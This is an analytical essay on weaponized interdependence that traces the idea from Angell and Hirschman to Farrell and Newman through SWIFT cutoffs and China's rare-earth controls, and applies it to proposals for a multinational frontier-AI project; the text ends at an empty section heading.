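# Weaponized interdependence: shared infrastructure as a means of coercion, and what it implies for a joint AI project

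## Why shared infrastructure was expected to restrain states

Weaponized interdependence is a state's use of its position in a shared network to spy on other states or deny them access. The term comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, but the dispute behind it is more than a century old. The dispute is over whether states that own or rely on something they all need, such as a pipeline, a payment network or a research laboratory, are less likely to attack or coerce one another, or whether the common need gives one of them a means of coercion. The question has returned because some researchers and officials want governments to build the most advanced artificial intelligence together, partly in the hope that states with a stake in one project will neither race against it nor attack it.

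### The case for restraint

The best-known version of this hopeful view dates from before the First World War, when Britain and Germany were competing to build battleships. The British writer Norman Angell thought both sides had misunderstood what a victory would bring. *The Great Illusion* (Angell, 1910) attacked the common belief that a nation's prosperity depends on its military power, and that a strong state can therefore enrich itself by conquering a weaker one.

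Angell argued that modern wealth depends on loans, shares and contracts, which hold their value only while people expect others to honor them. If a German army took London and confiscated British property, he reasoned, confidence in British contracts would collapse. German credit would then collapse too, because German finance and trade were so closely tied to Britain's, and Germany would lose more than it had seized. An occupier could avoid this by leaving private property alone, but then it would gain no wealth from the conquest. Angell cited Alsace, which Germany had annexed in 1871 without any individual German acquiring Alsatian property as a result.

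Angell also cited bond prices. If military power made a country rich and safe, investors should have trusted the great powers most, but they accepted lower returns from some small states. A Belgian government bond paying 3 percent a year sold for 96 and a German one paying the same sold for 82, so lenders earned about 3.1 percent from Belgium and 3.7 percent from Germany. Norway also borrowed more cheaply than Russia. This evidence is fairly weak because many things affect bond prices, and Angell himself acknowledged that a critic might credit the safety of small states to treaties of neutrality.

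The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* points out that Angell claimed only that war was irrational, though many people remember him as having declared it impossible shortly before 1914. In the preface to the 1913 edition of *The Great Illusion*, he wrote that his argument was "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". He expected restraint to follow once governments and publics accepted the economics. That restraint depended heavily on what leaders believed and how much they cared about prosperity, which did not prevent war in 1914.

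The argument also has a narrower gap, which matters more for shared infrastructure. Angell's conqueror suffers because nobody can confine a credit collapse to one country. But if a state can shut off a pipeline's supply to one customer and keep selling to the others, most of the damage falls on that customer, and much of Angell's reason for restraint disappears.

### Unequal dependence as a source of power

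Albert Hirschman, an economist who had fled Nazi Germany, took up that possibility in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1945. Both partners gain from trade, but the one that could more easily do without the exchange can threaten to end it. His later essay *Beyond asymmetry* describes the book as a study of such asymmetries and of how states might manipulate them. This is uncomfortable for anyone who shares Angell's hopes, because the gains from trade are themselves the source of the leverage. The more a country benefits from an exchange, the more it will concede to keep it.

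Hirschman also described a "supply effect", by which a state can use trade to build up stocks and shift its business toward reliable partners, making itself harder to coerce. The economist Barry Eichengreen, in a column on interest.co.nz, sees the same behavior today as states stockpile rare earths and try to become self-sufficient in semiconductors. The difference, in his view, is that international financial markets were inactive when Hirschman wrote and are now a major arena of economic pressure.

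The share of a good that a country imports is a poor guide to how much the country depends on its suppliers. In *Power and Interdependence*, a standard work of international relations first published in 1977, Keohane and Nye (2012) distinguish two kinds of exposure. Sensitivity is how quickly and how badly a disruption hurts a country while its policies stay the same. Vulnerability is how much the disruption still hurts after the country has changed its policies to cope.

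They illustrate this with two countries that each import 35 percent of their oil. Suppose, using invented figures, that a price rise costs country A and country B $10 billion each in the first year. Country A can switch to domestic wells, which cuts its loss to $1 billion a year from the second year. Country B has no alternative and keeps losing $10 billion a year. The two are equally sensitive to the price rise, but B is ten times as vulnerable. After five years, A has lost $14 billion and B has lost $50 billion. A supplier who wanted political concessions would have lasting leverage only over B. For members of a shared system, the corresponding figure is the exit cost, which is what a participant loses by leaving, including the cost of a replacement.

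Keohane and Nye's historical cases show how far the two measures can diverge. Soviet grain purchases between 1972 and 1975 drove American grain prices up sharply, so the United States was highly sensitive to them. But instead of selling the grain, the United States could store it, let domestic prices fall or give more food away abroad, whereas the Soviet Union's main alternative to buying it was to slaughter livestock and cut meat consumption. The United States therefore had the leverage, provided that domestic groups with an interest in the trade did not take over the policy.

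Vulnerability also depends on whether a state can change the rules. In the late 1960s, Britain and the United States were both exposed to speculators and foreign central banks selling their currencies. The United States could change the monetary system with consequences it considered tolerable, and it did so in August 1971. Britain was more vulnerable because it did not have that option.

Even so, a state that depends more on another will not necessarily obey it. Keohane and Nye stress that the weaker state may care more about the outcome and be more willing to suffer for it. They also stress that manipulating dependence tends to provoke counterstrategies, including military ones, as when Japan responded to the American embargo by going to war in 1941.

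### Proposals for a joint AI project

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through a program that gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computers can run the model. Compute means the chips and data centers used to train and run models.

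Model weights are a file that a thief or a departing partner can copy without removing the original, while compute is bulky, expensive and tied to a place. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, describe compute as easy to detect and cite an estimate that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could at that time assemble enough of it to train a leading model. A state that left a joint project with the weights but no compute would have little use for them, and one that had data centers but no weights would have to train its own model.

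Most of the proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The proposals are often called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported a pause in building bigger models if all the other big companies were willing, and said it had always been his "dream" that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near (reproduced in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes merging frontier efforts into a single secure and transparent project. The Future of Life Institute's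 *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposes moving frontier training runs into one facility and creating a separate agency to monitor everyone's compute.

Other plans under the same name have a different purpose. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* and CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) propose a European center to reduce Europe's reliance on foreign technology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends a partnership of "bridge powers", citing CERN and Airbus as precedents and including the members' sovereignty among its aims. Such projects might make their members harder to coerce, but they would not give the United States and China anything in common to lose. *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, cites the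 Simon Institute's count of 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that have used the label. It argues that the politically realistic version is one more laboratory trying to catch up, and that a version that would restrain the leading companies, a pause combined with a merger, is unlikely to happen.

MAGIC, the plan of Hausenloy and colleagues, is stricter than most. One highly secure facility would have the sole right to develop advanced AI, and member states would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute anywhere else. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" is modeled on the organization that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network, and would have a US-led group of states own the AI project. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave development to companies, without a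 new international body, and encourage foreign governments and citizens, including those of rival powers, to buy shares in those companies.

A joint project could reduce racing, in which states or companies cut corners on safety to be first, partly because it would have a monopoly. If only one project may build the most powerful systems, its managers have no competitor to outrun and can pause. Forethought argues that even a few months' pause at a critical point could be very valuable. But this restraint depends on a ban on rival projects, so it lasts only as long as states comply and can check on one another.

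The rest of the answer, like Angell's, is that a state with a share of the profits and some say in decisions has less reason to sabotage the project or start its own, because it loses something if the project fails. Bostrom presents investment as an alternative to "desperate acts of sabotage", and Forethought would extend benefits even to cooperative non-members to discourage them from stealing model weights or racing.

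The advocates are cautious about how strong this effect would be. Bostrom concedes that shares alone would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own programs, though they might reduce the urgency or scale of those programs. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, treat the idea that joint development could draw states into a wider system of AI rules as one of their more speculative suggestions. Forethought acknowledges that the coalition of democracies it proposes is less likely than a UN project to include China, a drawback that "could lead to racing or conflict". This is a serious weakness, because China may be the state whose restraint matters most, and it may have no stake in the project.

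### Ownership, votes and control

Even for members, much depends on what kind of stake they hold. Ownership is a claim on part of an enterprise's value or output. A vote is a say in its formal decisions. Control is the practical ability to make the enterprise run or stop, either physically, by being in charge of the machines, or legally, by issuing orders that the operator must obey. A state can have one of these without the others, though it is easy to assume otherwise.

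Under Bostrom's plan, an investor could receive most of a company's profits without controlling it. Some shares would carry one vote and others 1,000, but every share would earn the same profit. If one investor held 900 one-vote shares and the only other investor held a single 1,000-vote share, the first would collect 99.9 percent of the profits but could always be outvoted, 900 to 1,000. Even the investor with the most votes could be overruled by the host state, the state whose territory or law governs the company. In Bostrom's main example that is the United States, which could block a product or halt the development of more advanced models, even if it had promised never to confiscate foreign shares. Bostrom also expects that a host government might restrict sales of the most capable systems abroad, in which case foreign shareholders would own part of a profitable company whose best products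 their countries could not buy.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a real case of the same separation in Intelsat's early history. Members invested and voted in proportion to their use of the system, which gave the United States a 60.1 percent share at the start. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had established for the purpose, managed the satellites. European governments were therefore part-owners and voters in a network that an American firm ran. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) recommends a similar division for AI, in which other governments would influence a small number of decisions and the United States would direct the daily work.

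Formal rights can also lose their value when the physical asset lies in someone else's territory. Keohane and Nye describe an oil company whose contract lets it set the output and price of a country's petroleum. The company appears to have the stronger position until the government concludes that it can bear the consequences of changing the agreement on its own. After that, the government may have the stronger position. Bostrom would use this to protect foreign investors by spreading data centers over several countries. If the United States broke its promises, a government could, as a last resort, seize the data centers on its soil. It would gain the buildings and chips and could stop part of the project's work, but it could not continue that work itself without a copy of the weights.

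## How control of a network hub becomes leverage over other states

Hirschman, and later Keohane and Nye, mostly compared pairs of countries in which one needed the exchange more than the other. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at whole networks instead. It argues that a state can coerce a country it barely trades with if that country's payments or messages have to pass through a point the state controls. Their 2021 chapter, *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, contrasts this with traditional sanctions, which closed the sanctioning state's own market to the target. The newer kind cuts the target off from the infrastructure it uses to deal with everyone else.

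Networks tend to grow unequally, so that much of the traffic passes through a few hubs. Each hub lies within some state's territory or legal authority. If that state also has suitable laws and agencies, it can use the hub to watch other states or to shut them out.

### Why networks develop hubs

A network consists of members, such as banks or computers, and the links between them. Some members end up with more links than others, and one simple explanation is preferential attachment, in which new members tend to connect to those that already have the most links.

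Suppose bank A is linked to banks B, C and D, which are not linked to one another. In the simplest version of the model, a newcomer's chance of choosing a bank is proportional to the number of links that bank already has. A has three links and the others have one each, so the newcomer has a one-half chance of choosing A and a one-sixth chance of choosing each of the others. If it chooses A, the next newcomer's chance of choosing A is still one half, but its chance of choosing each of the other banks falls to one eighth. This can happen even if A's service is no better. After many arrivals, a few banks have a great many links and most have very few.

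Farrell and Newman add several other causes. Many services become more useful as more people use them, and operators often save money by routing traffic through a center. Central members also see more of what is going on, which gives others a reason to connect to them. Once a hub exists, a rival with a better product still has to persuade many users to move at the same time. Few people will leave Facebook for a service that protects their privacy better if their friends stay.

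The effect of removing one member from a network depends on the network's shape. If ten members form a ring, each linked only to its two neighbors, removing any one leaves the other nine in a line. All 36 pairs among them can still communicate, though the missing member's two neighbors are now eight steps apart instead of two. If the ten instead form a star, with nine members linked only to the one in the center, removing an outer member leaves the rest connected, but removing the center isolates the other nine, so none of their 36 pairs can communicate.

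The members might still prefer the star to the ring because it needs nine links instead of ten, and a message between two randomly chosen members takes 1.8 steps on average instead of about 2.8.

A state that controls the center would seldom want to destroy it, and does not need to, because it can cut a single link. The excluded member then loses all nine of its partners, while each of the others loses only one. In the ring, no member alone can isolate another, because the target still has its second neighbor. The star therefore allows targeted harm, which is missing from Angell's argument about a general collapse of credit. Its center can also read every message between the outer nine, whereas a member of the ring lies on a shortest route for at most 10 of the 36 pairs among the others.

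### What a state needs in order to use a hub

The panopticon effect is the power to gather information from what passes through a hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers could watch everyone else. To use this power, a state needs physical access to the hub or legal authority over the company that runs it. It also needs laws that permit collection and an agency that can interpret the data.

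The chokepoint effect is a state's power to deny others access to a network by controlling a hub. The state must be able to order the hub's operator to refuse certain customers, or to punish those who continue to deal with them. Those customers must also have few other routes. If the main hubs lie in two jurisdictions, the two governments usually have to act together.

A state can therefore have one power without the other. Farrell and Newman point out that European privacy laws limit the data that internet companies may collect or keep, which makes surveillance harder for European governments. The European Union's powers over finance are also fragmented, so it has struggled to use SWIFT, the service through which banks send one another payment instructions, even though SWIFT is based in Belgium.

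Neither power is new. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications infrastructure that international trade relied on, and planned to use it to disrupt its enemies' economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless technology that did not depend on British undersea cables.

States may join a network that exposes them to coercion because the risk is not obvious at first. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) suggests that even the state at the center often fails to notice its power early on. US Treasury officials, for example, initially resisted financial sanctions because they thought them counterproductive. The longer a state goes without using its hub for coercion, the safer the hub looks to other states. Private operators also cause less alarm than governments do, and Drezner thinks the state's visible role in energy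 and transport has made countries warier of joining those networks. Governments would own a joint AI project from the beginning, so countries might be similarly wary of joining it.

### The tests on finance and the internet

Farrell and Newman call their evidence a "plausibility probe", a check on whether the mechanism appears at all in real cases. They reconstructed the history of financial messaging and the internet from documents, earlier research and interviews with policymakers. People often described both networks as decentralized, which made them a reasonable challenge for a theory about hubs.

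SWIFT and the internet had both become centralized. SWIFT grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The engineers who designed the internet meant it to have no center, but about 97 percent of intercontinental traffic now runs through roughly 300 cables, and a handful of American companies handle a huge fraction of the world's data. Farrell and Newman also cite an estimate that 70 percent of web traffic passes through Amazon's data centers in Northern Virginia, though this figure deserves some caution because they acknowledge that the internet has become hard to map.

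"Weaponized Interdependence" predicts that the United States could use both finance and the internet for surveillance, but could more readily cut others off from finance. The Treasury could subpoena financial records and had an office to administer sanctions, so it could both spy and exclude if the Europeans agreed. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Treasury secretly searched the records of SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, for terrorist funding, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

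For the internet, the United States had surveillance laws and the National Security Agency (NSA), but no comparable agency that could tell technology companies to cut off foreigners. Successive administrations had also promised to let online business regulate itself. The NSA collected a great deal of information. Under a program called PRISM, the government compelled technology companies to hand over records on people outside the United States, and the agency also tapped the networks of telecommunications companies such as AT&T. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said, "This is a home game for us." Cutting off foreigners was rare by comparison. Farrell and Newman report an exceptional request to keep a service available during the 2009 protests in Iran, when an American official asked Twitter to postpone a technical shutdown.

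Size alone cannot explain why the same country, with the same market and armed forces, behaved differently in the two networks. Farrell and Newman also argue that if Washington and Brussels could have closed only their own markets to Iran, Iran could have turned to other financial partners.

The internet case is less conclusive about the role of institutions. American governments lacked the means to order cutoffs, but they also believed that an open internet served American interests, and either would explain their restraint. A chapter by Natasha Tusikov in the 2021 volume makes the institutional explanation look weaker. Stuster (2021) recounts in *The New Network Literature*, a review of the book, that WikiLeaks lost its main payment channels, its web domain and its storage at Amazon after pressure from the US government. The target was an organization, not a state, but the episode suggests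 that informal pressure on companies can sometimes substitute for a formal power to exclude.

### China's control of rare earths

In 2019, Farrell and Newman expected the mechanism to appear in supply chains, and they named China as a state increasingly able to use it. They reported that when the United States cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers, Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Their 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, *The Weaponized World Economy*, extended the argument to a world in which China uses its own chokepoints and the United States is also a target.

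A supply chain has a hub when most of a good passes through one stage that a single country dominates. Edward Fishman, a former US sanctions official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, not just market leadership. The dollar is involved in nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions, and Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips. China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals with uses in strong magnets, electronics and weapons. Until recently, it processed an estimated 99 percent of the heavier ones, according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy.

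In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China began to require a license for each export of seven rare earths. They included dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* (Freymann 2025) describes purchasing managers in North America, Europe and East Asia scrambling for supplies within weeks, and some factories discussing reduced shifts. *Mutually assured recession*, a commentary by the asset manager Evli, reports that China makes about 90 percent of rare-earth magnets and that the shortage forced Ford to close its Chicago plant in May.

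China went much further in October 2025. Its new rules added five more elements and, for the first time, covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). The United States had long applied the same kind of rule to semiconductors. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October rules for a year. On November 9, 2026, it extended the suspension by two months, to January 10, 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

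The April licensing rules remain in force, however. China has also kept part of an earlier set of restrictions. It has suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27, 2027, but still forbids exports of goods with military uses to American military users, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

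This fits the theory fairly well. China hosted the dominant stage of production, and its ministry could grant or refuse individual licenses, so it could hurt some customers more than others. Such a licensing system can give a state information as well as a way to deny supply. The gallium notice, for example, also imposed stricter checks on who would receive Chinese graphite and what they would use it for, and an official who reads the license applications learns something about foreign industry.

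It is harder to tell how much China gained from the controls. The two governments agreed to a truce soon after the first ones, but by then American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent and, in Evli's account, had essentially ended trade between the two countries. Both sides therefore had reasons to settle that were unrelated to magnets.

### When a hub gives less leverage than expected

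A state with a large share of a market has little leverage if its customers can buy elsewhere. Farrell and Newman accept this and give the example of the oil market, which has no single point of control because buyers can switch among many sellers. Drezner adds that fears of China exploiting its position in medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic proved exaggerated.

Researchers have also been slow to measure the alternatives available to dependent countries. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) notes that Hirschman defined dependence by how well a country could find substitutes if a trade relation ended, but that he and most of his successors, including Farrell and Newman, measured it by existing trade flows. Those flows can mislead, as Keohane and Nye's example of two oil importers shows.

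Farrell and Newman argue that networks are harder to leave than ordinary trade relationships. A country that quarrels with one supplier can look for another, but a bank that leaves the network used by every other bank has nobody to send messages to. This is convincing for SWIFT but less so for goods. *Weaponizing Interdependence & Global Value Chains* argues that network maps are a poor guide to physical products, and that analysts need to examine how companies along the supply chain depend on one another and what interest they have in keeping or escaping the chokepoint. It applies this approach to chip design software and chipmaking equipment to explain why some chokepoints last longer than others.

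Rare earths provide evidence for both sides. China withheld them from Japan during a dispute in 2010, and Drezner, citing research on the episode, concluded that this weakened China's power to coerce in the long term. But about fifteen years later China still refined about 90 percent of the world's supply, and its controls disrupted factories on three continents. Customers had had time to find substitutes but mostly did not find enough. A chokepoint that invites competition can evidently stay useful for a long time if the competition develops slowly.

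Companies are another obstacle, because they own most of the hubs and have their own interests. Gjesvik (2022), in *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence*, studied the companies that build and operate undersea cables and found that a shift in that market had significantly limited states' authority over the most important firms. This is a problem for the 2019 argument, which can read as if legal authority over a company were the same as control of it. But companies do not always resist. SWIFT refused an international request for its records in 1992 but complied with American subpoenas after the 2001 attacks. The outcome seems to depend on how much the government cares and what it can threaten, which cannot be inferred from jurisdiction alone.

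### Whether coercion changes policy, and how often

Even a painful cutoff may not produce the concession the state imposing it wants. Drezner observes that the first Trump administration's financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela had not led either government to concede. In the 2021 volume, Thomas Oatley credits earlier financial sanctions with hurting terrorist groups and pushing Iran into negotiations over its nuclear program, but judges them less effective against Russia. In the same book, Bruce Jentleson criticizes the theory for measuring a state's power with too little attention to whether the state gets its way.

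One reason for such failures is the target country's domestic politics. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence (2026)* criticizes Farrell and Newman for ignoring these politics and attributing a target's response to its position in the network. A government may refuse to yield because its supporters would punish it for yielding, or because the people who suffer most have no influence over it. Two equally exposed countries could therefore respond in opposite ways.

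Farrell and Newman's best reply is that they set out to explain who can coerce, not whose coercion succeeds. They can also point to the nuclear negotiations. Iran's foreign minister said in 2015 that the deal would depend on whether the United States wanted to lift its sanctions, and removing the SWIFT ban became an important part of the agreement. This shows that the cutoff had value as a bargaining chip, even though Iran faced many other sanctions.

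Drezner concludes that control of a hub makes attempts at coercion more likely but does not guarantee that they work. A state with a hub needs fewer allies to impose a sanction and loses less by doing so. It is also less afraid that a rival power will rescue the target, since competing networks are very difficult to build. These advantages make it tempting to coerce allies as well as enemies. Drezner notes that Washington's threats against European companies dealing with Iran worked, although its pressure on Iran itself did not. This is rather worrying for members of a shared project, because an alliance with the state that controls the hub may protect them less than they expect.

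Two case histories can show that a mechanism exists, but not how often it works. To learn that, researchers would also need to include the hubs that governments never tried to use and the threats that failed before anyone noticed them. The 2021 volume covers a wider range of cases, with mixed results. Drezner finds few successes in energy and transport. Emily Meierding concludes that the United States would struggle to use energy markets as a weapon, even with other states' help, because it does not dominate production or sales. A chapter on fighter aircraft finds that an important member can exclude another even from a fairly equal state-run project, but suffers more for doing so.

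More systematic work has begun. Farrell and Newman called in *Nature* in 2022 for network analysis to locate the vulnerable parts of the global economy, and *Economic Power in International Trade* examines the structure of world trade for the power to inflict unequal damage. Any count of successes will also depend on what qualifies as a case. Farrell and Newman have objected to people using their term for every kind of economic pressure. A tariff of 145 percent does not meet their definition, because it closes only the American market. China's licensing rules of April 2025 are a borderline case, since China was restricting its own exports. The October rules are closer to the definition, because they would have given China a say in sales between two other countries.

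## Who can order SWIFT to cut off banks

SWIFT carries messages between banks and holds no money. Suppose a Turkish company owes a German supplier €100,000, and the company's bank keeps a euro account with a bank in Frankfurt. The Turkish bank sends a SWIFT message asking the Frankfurt bank to deduct the amount from that account and pay the supplier. The money moves when the Frankfurt bank changes the balances on its own books. If SWIFT excluded the Turkish bank, it would still have its euros in Frankfurt and could request the payment by telephone or email. But the Frankfurt bank would have to confirm by hand that the request was genuine, which is slow and increases the risk of fraud, and it might decide that keeping the Turkish bank as a customer was not worth the trouble.

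Exclusion is therefore milder than an asset freeze, which would stop the Turkish bank from using its euros at all, or a transaction ban, which would forbid the Frankfurt bank to do any business with it. Exclusion still hurts because nearly every other bank uses the network. SWIFT now connects more than 11,500 institutions, according to its *Position Specification*, a recruitment document for its board. It carried an average of 11.2 billion messages a year between 2021 and 2023, according to *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten*, a Belgian bill on the network's supervision (Van den Heuvel, 2024).

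### Owners, directors and overseers

Banks founded SWIFT in 1973 to replace the telex. It is a cooperative under Belgian law, owned by about 2,400 financial institutions, according to SWIFT's account of how it handles sanctions. Until a reform in 2026, these owners elected a board of 25 directors. Countries whose banks used the network most held the most shares. The six countries with the most shares could propose two directors each, the next ten could propose one each, and the remaining countries shared three. SWIFT said the board's composition "reflects the usage" of its services.

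These rules kept any one country from dominating the board, but a seat did not protect a country's banks from being cut off. Russian banks used the network enough to gain a seat in 2015, and the European Union cut several of them off in 2022.

The central banks of the G10, eleven rich economies including the United States, oversee SWIFT together with the European Central Bank. The National Bank of Belgium leads this oversight. Since 2012, a wider forum has included the central banks of China, India, Russia and others. The overseers mainly want to ensure that the network works safely. Financial Forum's *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)*, by the National Bank's head of SWIFT oversight, lists five expectations, covering risk management, information security, reliability, technology planning and communication with users. None of them concerns which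 countries' banks SWIFT should serve. Until recently, the overseers had no legal power to enforce these expectations and relied on agreement and persuasion.

### American access to the messages

The United States began using SWIFT for surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001, although it neither hosted SWIFT nor controlled its board. It could do so because SWIFT stored a copy of every message at both of its data centers, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia. Even a payment from Madrid to Milan therefore left a record on American soil, which the Treasury could demand with an administrative subpoena, an order that does not need a judge's approval. The Treasury's searches, known as the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, stayed secret until American newspapers revealed them in June 2006.

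European privacy regulators objected, and SWIFT reorganized its storage. From the end of 2009, it kept messages sent within Europe at European centers, including a new one in Switzerland. This made the messages harder for the US to subpoena, so Washington had to negotiate with the EU. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 but approved a revised one in July. It lets the US Treasury obtain batches of messages if Europol, the EU's police agency, confirms that the request meets certain conditions.

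American access changed because the copies were moved to Europe, since SWIFT's owners and overseers stayed the same. The EU could then have ended the program, but it only set conditions, partly because European governments wanted the intelligence too. The panopticon effect in this case depended mainly on where the data was, which a company can change within a few years.

### Cutoffs by order of the European Union

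A government can cut a bank off from SWIFT only by making SWIFT do it. SWIFT maintains that it has no authority to make sanctions decisions and cannot choose which country's sanctions to follow. As a Belgian company, it must obey EU regulations. All 27 member governments must agree to EU sanctions, so Belgium, like any other member, can block an EU cutoff but cannot impose one by itself.

SWIFT first disconnected banks under sanctions in March 2012, during the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. The EU prohibited messaging companies from serving the roughly 30 Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT cites Regulation 267/2012 as the legal basis. SWIFT (2012) announced the disconnection two days before it took effect, and its chief executive, Lázaro Campos, said, "This EU decision forces Swift to take action." In January 2016, the EU took many of the banks off its list under the nuclear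 agreement reached the previous year, and SWIFT reconnected them.

The US government had pressed hard for the 2012 order. That February, a Senate committee approved a bill to penalize SWIFT and its directors if the company kept serving Iranian banks. The version that became law in August exempted a messaging company that had cut off the banks because its own government required it. An EU order therefore protected SWIFT from US penalties. This mattered later, when the EU changed its policy while US policy stayed the same.

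SWIFT refused to cut off banks when no government could compel it to. In October 2014, after calls to disconnect Israel and Russia, SWIFT (2014) declared that it would not make "unilateral decisions" of this kind under political pressure. The European Parliament had supported disconnecting Russia, but it does not impose sanctions.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 produced the unanimity that had been missing. The EU amended Regulation 833/2014, its main law on economic sanctions against Russia, and has since extended the exclusions several times. The largest steps were these:

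| Date | Russian banks affected | EU measure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 7 | Ban on messaging services |
| June 2022 | 3 more, including Sberbank, the largest | Ban on messaging services |
| March 2025 | 13 more | Ban on messaging services |
| July 2025 | 22 more, for a total of 45 | Regulation 2025/1494, which turned the messaging ban into a transaction ban |
| July 2026 | Counts differ | 21st sanctions package |
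| Proposed in November 2026 | About 60 more | Transaction ban and removal from SWIFT |

In 2022, the EU also excluded four banks in Belarus, under Regulation 765/2006.

European governments at first spared the banks whose exclusion would have done the most damage. The EU had the legal power to exclude Sberbank and Gazprombank from the start, but it left Sberbank connected until June 2022, and Gazprombank for longer, because Europe depended on Russian gas and oil and its companies needed a way to pay for them.

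The July 2025 measure was broader than its predecessors. The earlier measures were messaging bans, which apply to companies like SWIFT. The July measure was a transaction ban, which forbids everyone subject to EU law from doing business with the listed banks. SWIFT had to disconnect the newly listed banks, but they would have lost their European customers even if it had not.

The number of banks the EU sanctioned in July 2026 is uncertain. Telyashev (2026), in *Еврокомиссия представила проект 22-го пакета санкций*, a report for the Russian state broadcaster, says the 21st package covered 94 banks and took effect on 24 July. *The EU extends sanctions to nearly all major Russian banks*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), counts nearly 50 additional banks, but it may describe a different round. Either figure may differ from the number of banks that lost SWIFT access.

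On 23 November 2026, the European Commission proposed another round of sanctions against Russia. "All 60 banks will be removed from the SWIFT system," its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in a statement quoted in Anadolu Agency's *European Commission presents latest sanctions package against Russia* (2026). The Commission asked governments to approve the package by the end of December. Two days after the announcement, Kommersant's *ЕС готовит саммит для обсуждения 22-го пакета санкций против России* (2026) described preparations for a summit on this "22nd package", and no adoption had been reported by early December. The same name has been used for the roughly 1,600 people and organizations that EU ministers added to the sanctions list on 12 October, as in Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026).

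### The suspension of Iranian banks in November 2018

The 2018 cutoff of Iranian banks does not fit this pattern. In May of that year, President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran, and his administration announced that American sanctions would return in full on 5 November. The EU still supported the agreement and had not renewed its ban on serving the Iranian banks. In August, it instead updated its blocking statute, a regulation that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions.

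The US Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, then warned publicly that SWIFT could face American sanctions if it kept serving the Iranian banks on Washington's list. The exemption in the 2012 law no longer helped SWIFT, because no European order required it to exclude the banks. On 5 November, the day the American sanctions returned, SWIFT announced that it was suspending certain Iranian banks.

SWIFT did not mention the United States when it explained the decision. It still calls the suspension a regrettable "isolated event", and says it acted in the interest of the stability and integrity of the global financial system and "based on an assessment of the economic situation". It cites an EU regulation for every other cutoff it lists, but not for this one.

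The timing makes it very likely that the American threat was decisive, but SWIFT's explanation may still be sincere. Washington could have disrupted payments worldwide by freezing the company's assets or forbidding American banks to deal with it, so a manager who wanted to protect the financial system would have had good reason to give way. The blocking statute also gave SWIFT a reason not to cite American sanctions openly, since doing so could have amounted to admitting that it had broken European law.

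SWIFT risked more by refusing in 2018 than it had in 2014. Campaigners and members of the European Parliament could embarrass the company, but the United States could punish it and its directors, some of whom worked for American banks. Iran's business was worth very little by comparison. In 2010, before the first cutoff, Iranian institutions sent or received about 2 million of the network's roughly 4 billion messages, or one in 2,000.

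The EU may be able to force a cutoff alone by law, and the United States by threat, which qualifies Farrell and Newman's rule that two governments usually have to act together when a hub is exposed to both. Neither can guarantee that a bank stays connected. The EU tried to in 2018, but its blocking statute could only add a European penalty for obeying Washington, without removing the American penalty for refusing. So even a bank on good terms with the host state has secure access to SWIFT only if both the EU and the United States tolerate it.

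This is a single case, and it was unusually easy for Washington. Iran was a small target and already isolated, and most large European companies were leaving anyway. The United States might find it harder to force out a major trading nation's banks, because other members of the network would lose far more.

### What exclusion did to trade and payments

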